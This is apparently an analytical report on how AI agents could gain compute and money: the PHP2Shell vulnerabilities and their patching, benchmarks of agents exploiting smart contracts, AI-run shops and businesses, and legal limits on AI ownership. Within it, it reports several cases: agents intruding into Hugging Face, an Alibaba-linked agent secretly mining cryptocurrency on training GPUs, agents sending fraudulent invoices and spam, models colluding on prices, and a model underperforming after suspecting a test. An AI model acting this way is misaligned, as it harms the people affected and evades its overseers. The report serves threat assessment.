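OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face through flaws in one company's software. When millions of servers share flawed software, anyone who knows about the flaw may be able to enter any of them until their owners install a fix. The number of insecure computers can therefore change greatly within a day, as it did in October 2026 after researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP.

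PHP is a free programming language that web servers use to build pages when someone visits a site. By some estimates in Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026), it runs on more than 70% of websites. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria points out that it also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let someone run their own commands on a server without having an account on it.

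### Two years from the first sign to the fix

The security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP in 2024. A limited budget narrowed the scope of the audit, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains PHP. According to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws while fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported. The developers suspected that an intruder could exploit the flaw, but they found no way to do so.

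They drew up several fixes, but all had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or forcing many outside programmers to change their code. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

In 2026 the foundation joined Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that it otherwise restricts. The security company Calif began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a working attack based on the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and both OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found more ways to exploit it.

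The reports proved that a weakness the developers already partly knew about was dangerous, and the foundation then made repairing it the top priority. The foundation's account doesn't separate the AI models' work from that of Calif's researchers, so we can't tell how long either would have taken alone.

### A leak before the release

The foundation prepared the fix in secret and gave it early to large web hosts and software distributors so they could protect their customers quickly. On 20 October, at around 15:00 UTC, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. A forum user had broken the embargo without knowing about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept spreading after the company deleted it, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP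 says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

The foundation brought the release forward by one day, to 21 October, but the fix was still being packaged. Early that day the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, published it without waiting for the others. The foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of working attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are unconvincing. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, which partly supports Lorenc's concern, but publishing early protected Chainguard's customers while putting other PHP users at greater risk.

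Many owners took their sites offline or restricted them until they could install the fix. Greig reports that companies and governments took down hundreds of sites, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services. An owner can protect a server this way before repairing it, but few can do so for long.

### Millions of attempts and few known successes

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes afterwards, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the next day. Yet *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German and Dutch officials said they had seen no attack succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said his staff had expected attackers to move much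 faster.

Some attacks worked under easier conditions. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful intrusions on decoy servers that he had set up to be easy to enter. In a contest, another researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unrepaired server containing $2,000 in Bitcoin (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*). The security company Trail of Bits said it had an attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, but it kept the details private.

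As of 26 October, there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, then withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm the connection.

The lack of reports was weak evidence at that point, because only nine days had passed since the first recorded attempt, and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure that Air and colleagues cite. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That question would probably not have come up if attackers had broken into thousands of companies.

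The difficulty of the attack probably mattered more than the speed of repair. In April 2026, a flaw in cPanel, a program that many companies use to manage web hosting, became public. Several groups appeared to be exploiting it within 24 hours, according to Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* (2026), and thousands of servers soon showed signs of ransomware, which locks an owner's files until they pay. PHP had many more users, so a flaw that was as easy to exploit could have done far more damage.

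### Measuring exposure and repair

To estimate how many computers a flaw leaves insecure, an assessor would need to know how many machines are exposed, how soon attacks begin, how quickly owners install the fix, and how many owners never install it.

Estimates of the number of machines running PHP agree fairly well. VirusTotal (2026), a security service owned by Google, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running it. The security company Modat counted 4.4 million internet-facing PHP services on the day before the release, in *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Both figures are upper limits on how many machines an attacker could break into through these flaws, because they include servers that already had the fix or were too hard to attack. They also don't cover other weaknesses, such as exposed credentials, that updating PHP wouldn't fix.

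The first recorded attempt to exploit the PHP flaws came before the flaws were disclosed, four days ahead of the fix. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. Large-scale attacks began within an hour of the announcement.

Installation times varied widely. Deniz updated more than 300 websites in 24 hours using software that already listed which version each server ran. Other operators spent the first day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many owners fall years behind on updates. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* examined 316,500 sites that used the publishing software WordPress and disclosed their PHP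 version. Only about 30% had a current update, and more than 20% ran a version that had received no official support since November 2022.

The share of systems that owners never repair is the hardest to estimate. Cisco's security research group, Talos, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might not receive a fix. Modat found that about 79% of the services with a known version ran one that PHP no longer supports. VirusTotal's figure is much lower, at least 758,000 of 5.1 million addresses, or about 15%.

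The two scans differ largely because many servers don't reveal their version. VirusTotal's 15% is a minimum, measured against all the addresses it found, while Modat's 79% leaves out servers with an unknown version, which may be better maintained. Some owners of servers with unsupported versions can also repair them, because PHP published source-code fixes for three older versions. Talos's estimate of one half is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain middle figure.

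Let *f* be the share of vulnerable servers that never receive the fix, and *h* the number of days it takes for half of the others to receive it. If installation continues at a steady rate, the share still exposed after *t* days is:

E(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The first column of results in the table uses Talos's estimate for *f* and assumes that *h* is seven days. The next column doubles the speed of installation, and the last reduces the share never repaired to 40%.

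| Days since the fix | *f* = 50%, *h* = 7 | *f* = 50%, *h* = 3.5 | *f* = 40%, *h* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 75% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 14 | 62.5% | 53.1% | 55% |
| 28 | 53.1% | 50.2% | 43.8% |
| 56 | 50.2% | 50.0% | 40.2% |

Doubling the speed of installation lowers the share of servers exposed after two weeks by about nine percentage points. It makes almost no difference after eight weeks, because nearly all the servers still exposed by then are ones that nobody will repair. Neither change helps much in the first hour. On the first set of assumptions, 99.8% of servers would still have been exposed 45 minutes after the announcement, when Cloudflare had already seen tens of thousands of attempted attacks. Owners who had received the fix beforehand or taken their sites offline were safer then.

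The seven days are an assumption, and real owners don't install updates at such a steady rate. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* records how many services move from a vulnerable version to a repaired one each day, so its data can be used to check the assumption.

New flaws also make repaired servers insecure again. By 26 October, researchers had reported another PHP flaw, which did not get an emergency fix (Fadilpašić, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, 2026). A further flaw had emerged by 23 November (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026). A server that was safe on 22 October might have needed another update a month later.

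### Does AI help defenders or attackers more?

People who think AI favours defenders point out that a program's makers can search it first and repair flaws before anyone else knows about them. The PHP flaws were more than a decade old, according to Whittaker, and Calif needed less than two weeks to show that they were dangerous. Once developers remove an old flaw, it is gone from every updated copy. If defenders search with the best models before attackers have them, they could greatly reduce the number of old flaws left to find.

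AI companies have set up programmes to give defenders this head start. Besides joining Patch the Planet, the PHP Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in a project with Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work. The foundation also uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check whether reported attacks work. A grant from Alpha-Omega helped it set up a security team in May 2026. However, the head start lasts only until attackers have comparable models, and it doesn't help projects that nobody maintains.

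The argument that attackers have the advantage is that every step after a flaw's discovery is slow. The foundation released a fix 71 days after Calif's report, even though its developers had been working on the problem since 2024. AI also increases the number of reports that maintainers have to check. Between 1 July and the release, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker notes that the number of contributors has stayed about the same while reports have increased.

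Secrecy may also become harder to rely on. Two teams reported the same underlying problem on the same day, which suggests that others with similar tools could have found it. Publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw, and Krazit says the companies involved kept the PHP flaws quiet because current models can produce working attacks so quickly.

An intruder who can use any server needs only one unrepaired machine, while defenders have to protect them all. But someone who wants a bank's money has to enter a system that gives access to it, and an AI that wants to run copies of itself needs suitable hardware. The owners of expensive GPUs have more reason than most to install updates promptly.

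AI-assisted discovery of flaws is probably a net benefit to owners who install updates, as long as defenders have better models than attackers. It may leave owners of neglected servers worse off, because every flaw that defenders publish gives attackers another way into machines that will stay unpatched.

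## Tests of AI agents on insecure cryptocurrency contracts

Flaws in software can give an intruder money as well as computers. The most direct cases involve smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to rules in their code. They run on a blockchain, a public record of transactions copied across many computers. Some contracts lend out deposits, and others exchange currencies. No employee approves each payment, so if an error in the code lets someone withdraw other users' money, the contract pays it out. In November 2025 an attacker used such an error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies. The security expert Bruce Schneier has long considered smart contracts a bad idea because "a human process is actually a security feature".

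A cryptocurrency contract's balance is public, so researchers can measure in dollars how much an attack would steal, whereas the value of a web server flaw to an intruder is hard to estimate. Researchers can also copy a blockchain as it stood at a particular moment and let an agent attack the copy, which puts nobody's funds at risk. Open-source contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion, according to Yukseloglu's *EVMbench* (2026).

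### Simulated thefts from past contracts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. The work was a project of Anthropic's fellows programme. The researchers gave ten AI models up to eight attempts at each contract, with an hour per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the agent finished with at least 0.1 more units of the blockchain's own currency than it had at the start. Between them, the models successfully attacked 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

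The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. They set that date at 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the other models. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of these 34 newer contracts, or 56%, and took at most $4.6 million. Since the success rate for the whole set was 51%, memory probably wasn't the main reason the agents succeeded. The dollar total was much lower than for the whole set because the amount an agent takes depends mostly on how much money the contract holds.

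Two of the 19 contracts supplied 92% of the money. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million altogether, $3.5 million of it from a single contract. GPT-5 also exploited that contract but took only $1.12 million from it, so counting successes alone would have hidden this difference between the models.

Xiao and colleagues found that the total taken in simulated attacks on the 2025 contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. That total depends heavily on one or two contracts, so it can jump whenever a model solves one of them. The share of contracts solved is a steadier measure, and it rose from 2% to 56% in the same year.

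Each agent also began with a million units of the blockchain's currency, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An AI with no money might be unable to afford some of the same attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about how it would get its first funds.

### The cost of finding a flaw

Every contract in SCONE-bench had a flaw that someone had already exploited. A real thief would have to search for flawed contracts among sound ones, so the researchers also tested agents on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts released on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that met several conditions, including recent trading, published code and at least $1,000 available to trade. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two unknown flaws, which were worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

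Let *p* be the chance that a contract has a flaw the agent can exploit, *V* the average amount it then takes, and *c* the cost of checking one contract. The expected profit per contract is:

*pV* − *c* = (2 ÷ 2,849) × $1,847 − $1.22 ≈ $0.08

That comes to a profit of $218 over the whole search, enough to rent a machine to run one of the smaller Qwen models for about five to nine days. The result also depended a lot on luck, since there were only two finds and one fewer would have meant a loss.

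Searching will probably get cheaper. Xiao and colleagues report that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. But even a free search would have brought in only $3,694 from these contracts. To make much more, an AI would have to find flaws that these agents missed or look where there was more money.

A misaligned AI would also have competitors. The researchers tried to warn the developers of one flawed contract and got no answer, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract, and four days after the agents found its flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

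### Newer tests and conflicting results

OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released another benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws from 40 professional audits and audit competitions. In the part of the test where agents try to drain funds, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. OpenAI warns that many heavily used contracts have had more scrutiny than those in the benchmark and may be harder to attack. The auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found that at least four of the flaws labelled as serious were not exploitable in practice.

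A month later, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reported a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen. They tested five agents on all 22 contracts, and none produced a profitable attack on any of them, although the best agent identified 65% of the flaws in a separate test.

In May, Anthropic researchers updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts that attackers had robbed since the start of 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds. The next-best model took about $20 million. Across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the amount taken had doubled every 0.7 months.

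Mythos Preview is newer than the models Peng and colleagues tested, but that can't fully explain the difference, because older Anthropic models also took money from the 2026 contracts. The set-up probably mattered too. Peng's agents had to obtain whatever currency an attack required, whereas agents in the original SCONE-bench started with plenty of money and had eight attempts. Peng's conditions are more realistic for an AI that starts with nothing. I still put more weight on the May result as a guide to current models, since Peng's tests ended in early March and the models have improved quickly.

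*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these collections, with 541 past thefts. In June, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million from copies of 200 contracts at an average cost of $2.39 per contract. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, took $44.7 million at $0.37 per contract. These costs don't include searching for flaws, because the researchers told the agents what kind of flaw each contract had and which part of the code contained it.

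| Test | Contracts or flaws | Result | Simulated funds taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, all past thefts | 405 | 207 solved by ten models together | $550.1 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, thefts after training | 34 | 19 solved by three models together | $4.6 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 flaws found | $3,694 |
| OpenAI | Some of 117 flaws | 71.0% score for the best agent | Not counted |
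| Peng and colleagues | 22 | No success in 110 pairings | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 | All solved by the best model | $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 | 44% of the original thieves' profit, on average | $57.4 million |

As in the self-replication tests, researchers instructed the agents to attack, so these results measure only capability.

### Checking contracts before release

Developers can use the same agents to look for flaws before they release a contract. This matters more for contracts than for most software, because developers often can't change a contract afterwards. Of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 let the developers replace the code.

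A developer can run an agent on their own contract for a few dollars, while a thief looking for flawed contracts has to pay for all the searches that find nothing. In the test on new contracts, running GPT-5 cost $1,738 for each flaw it found. But this doesn't help if the developers have abandoned the contract or don't check it.

A contract isn't necessarily safe because an agent found no flaws in it. When Peng and colleagues reran EVMbench with more combinations of models and software, the best agent found 47.5% of the flaws. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one problem, which matters more to an auditor than to a thief. The benchmarks also don't penalise false alarms, which take up auditors' time.

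Even so, a cheap check would have been worthwhile for some victims, since all or nearly all of the agents spotted the flaw in six of Peng's 22 robbed contracts. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter and human auditors for the rest. Zhou works for BlockSec, which sells blockchain security services and so benefits if people keep paying for human audits, but a 47.5% detection rate is a good reason to keep human audits.

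Agents are worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. In Huang's tests, GPT-5.5 produced a working repair in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the original attack 98.9% of the time, but only 1.1% did so while keeping the contract working for ordinary users.

### Thefts by people

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). That is more than 300 times the $4.6 million that AI agents took in simulated thefts from the newer SCONE-bench contracts.

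The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that thieves took over $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency during 2025, as reported in The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. Fortune (2025) reports that three thefts made up more than two-thirds of the total. On 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in about 20 minutes. Martin (2026) reports in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* that two analysis companies blamed North Korea with high confidence.

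Thefts from contracts are usually much smaller. In Huang's collection, the median theft brought in $49,000, while the mean was $2.1 million because a few were enormous. The largest, at $513 million, accounted for nearly half the total.

The biggest thefts also tend to use methods that these benchmarks don't cover. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that relied on deceiving people or obtaining secret keys, because they considered these beyond their agent's abilities. Binance's first investigation suggested that the hackers had got in through an engineer's laptop. Rivas (2026) reports in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* that breaches of wallets, which store the keys that control cryptocurrency, accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million lost in November 2026.

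An AI that could break into company computers or deceive employees could steal far more money than one that only attacked cryptocurrency contracts. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems had some of the necessary skills, but a cryptocurrency exchange has more reason than Hugging Face to guard its systems.

### Stolen money and usable money

Anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency from one address to the next, because the ledger is public. A thief who controls the funds still has to find someone who will accept them. Exchanges can refuse money from a known theft or lock the account that receives it. Companies that issue certain currencies can freeze particular holdings. Five days after the Bybit theft, the FBI published about 50 addresses linked to the hackers and asked companies to block transactions from those addresses.

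Some currencies have no issuer that can do this. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) reports that about $2.4 billion of the money from Binance was in Bitcoin and Ether, which may put it beyond any issuer's reach.

Within a day of the theft, Binance said it had frozen about $3 billion. By 22 November, $2.85 billion was frozen, or about 45% of the total, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets that investigators had linked to the attack. Neither figure covers the remaining $1.1 billion or so, some of which may already have been usable.

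Freezing stolen money keeps it from the thief but doesn't return it to the owner. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reports that the first major recovery came more than a month after the theft and amounted to $28 million, less than half of one percent of the stolen money. The frozen share matters more than the recovered share in judging what an AI could gain, because an AI can't pay for computers with funds it can't move.

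A quick response can limit how much an attacker steals. In 2022 an attacker created about $570 million worth of Binance's own currency but got away with only about $115 million after the company stepped in (Matthews 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). Chainalysis, quoted in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, says defenders can now sometimes detect attacks on contract-based services and even reverse them.

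Ordinary bank money has more of these safeguards built in. A bank can hold a suspicious payment and question the customer, or ask the receiving bank to send the money back. It also normally knows who owns each account, and a court can order it to freeze one. Banks don't always act in time, but a thief has to get past them before the money moves. A theft from a smart contract may involve no one but the thief, who faces obstacles later, when trying to spend the money.

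North Korean hackers have overcome those obstacles. Chainalysis estimates that they had stolen $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, and much of the money reportedly pays for nuclear weapons. But their government protects them from arrest and can spend the proceeds. An AI acting alone would have no such protection and would probably need human helpers or careless sellers.

A misaligned AI might also need much less money. Renting a few machines costs thousands of dollars, and a theft of that size is unlikely to draw a response from the FBI and every large exchange. The figures on frozen funds all come from enormous thefts, so they don't show how much of the money from a small theft anyone would freeze. Companies that track stolen funds could help by reporting what share thieves manage to spend, by size of theft. Exchanges and police would have less reason to freeze money that an AI earned lawfully.

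## AI agents that earn and hold money

To earn money lawfully, an AI would need customers and would have to charge them more than it spent. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, to test whether the agents can make a profit.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, went by Claudius. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

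Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where employees could get it free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The steepest loss began when an employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius bought many and sold them for less than it paid.

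Employees also talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes. It let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When someone questioned the point of an employee discount in a shop whose customers were nearly all employees, Claudius agreed and announced it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

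Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what customers asked. An AI with this weakness would have trouble both earning money and keeping it, since other people would try to get the money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and could collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a product before quoting a price and a delivery date. Prices rose, delivery estimates became longer and more realistic, and weeks with a loss became rare. The business expanded to New York and London.

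Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Karnofsky's millions of copies would have this problem too, so adding more of them would not necessarily improve their decisions.

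Claudius still made mistakes that could have been expensive. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test it, who manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

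The office was in some ways an easy place to do business, with free labour and customers a few steps away, but it was also full of people who enjoyed tricking the AI shopkeeper. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of businesses that serve the public. A San Francisco shop opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000, and by September it was losing money fast. A café in Stockholm did better in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but that is a short period and novelty may have brought people in.

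### Simulated profits and real losses

Agents do much better in simulations. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests how well an agent runs a simulated vending machine, partly because acquiring capital is "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for instance by misreading a delivery schedule and never recovering.

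The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each agent $500 and a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

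A low score may not mean a model is bad at business. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model had read the paper describing the test and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices.

In a competitive version of the vending simulation, three models could email one another under pseudonyms. They quickly began to coordinate prices, but each was scored on its own balance, and the agreement didn't last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

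No agent made a profit in the latest tests with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

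| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Spending (revenue plus loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $1,410 |
| All three | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $3,568 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor, because it read the delivery rule too literally. Claude's businesses sold things people wanted, such as permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but advertising cost more than the sales brought in.

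Claude turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, which is about $70 less than Claude spent. Three days is also a short time for a new business to turn a profit. Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business therefore seems fair, although these figures leave out the cost of running the models.

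Model time can be an agent's largest expense. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, spent about $360 on real transactions and used about $2,800 of model time. One agent sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices at once. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much email that someone complained publicly. Some agents will evidently turn to fraud or spam when told to earn money without limits on how they do it.

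### Paid remote work

An AI could earn money without advertising or holding stock by selling its labour. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete projects that clients had already paid human freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Its 240 projects took people more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

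When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety, calculated that this agent would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that the freelancers had earned. The agent had therefore succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

The success rate then rose about sixfold in less than a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs*, and Yanakiev (2026) found a top score of 15.8% on the public leaderboard on 7 September. At 15.8%, an agent would complete about 38 of the 240 projects. Those projects would be worth about $23,000 at average value, or $11,000 if they were as cheap as the ones the first agent completed.

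Newer models still fall short in other tests of real work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October met 65% of the requirements, but that the company would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models did not meet that standard either. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

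The tasks in these tests are also well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They leave out much of what a freelancer does to earn a living, such as finding clients, working out what they want and building a reputation. An agent that failed on five projects out of six would soon have a bad reputation, unless it could tell in advance which jobs it could do.

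### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In the business tests, researchers had told the agents to make money. The best-known case of an agent apparently seeking money without being asked comes from a Chinese team linked to the technology company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about building ROME, a model for carrying out long tasks with software tools, and describes the incident in a few paragraphs.

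Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged servers used for training that were trying to reach parts of the internal network. Some of their traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for newly issued coins. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts continued. When the developers compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the traffic matched periods when an agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's GPUs for mining, although its tasks required neither.

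The developers don't say how much the mining earned or who would have received the coins. It probably earned little, because GPU mining has paid poorly since 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency mined that way, stopped relying on miners. The paper describes only the effects on the team, which lost computing power and faced legal risk.

The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools by rewarding success. This could mean that the agent sought resources to help with its tasks, as Omohundro's argument predicts, or only that training happened to produce some strange behaviour. The developers published none of the agent's reasoning, so we can't tell which. It's also unclear which model was responsible. The paper refers to the reward-based training of an agent, but it describes the incident in a section about collecting training examples, a stage that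 involved several models.

A person may also have caused the mining, either by planting instructions in material the agent read or, in the case of an employee, by setting it up. The developers say the logs show that the agent started the relevant actions itself. That is evidence against an employee running the software directly, but not against planted instructions. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, calls the case an example of rogue AI but accepts that nobody knows why it happened. He points out that the developers had no legal duty to report it or to let outsiders investigate. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) that the developers tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training.

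I think this is weak evidence that agents seek money without being told to. It is stronger evidence that an agent with access to GPUs can divert them, and that ordinary network monitoring can detect this.

### Who can legally own the money

In the business tests, the money always belonged to a person or a company, because only a legal person can own property, sign a contract or be sued. People and organisations such as companies are legal persons, but software is not. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that expressly rule out personhood for AI. A company can own money that an AI manages, but the company needs people too. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, and Britain requires at least one.

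Banks also have to know who their customers are. Before opening an account for an individual, a US bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and must then verify the person's identity. For a company, it generally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% and one person who controls the business. Cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States and the European Union also have to check their customers' identities.

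An agent can therefore operate an account, but a person or company is responsible for it. Andon Labs, for example, signed the lease on the Stockholm café. Identity can be an issue even on routine sign-up forms. In the December test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on such forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter one, calling it "a false statement about identity".

Payment companies have built systems on the same principle, in which an agent spends money with its owner's permission. Visa and Mastercard announced programmes in April 2025 that give an agent a substitute for the card number, and the cardholder can restrict how the agent uses it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses a digitally signed "mandate" to record what the user has authorised. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a system that month that gives the agent a token that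 works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Some newer products give the agent a small balance of its own. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had a checking account with $250 and a virtual card with a $100 limit.

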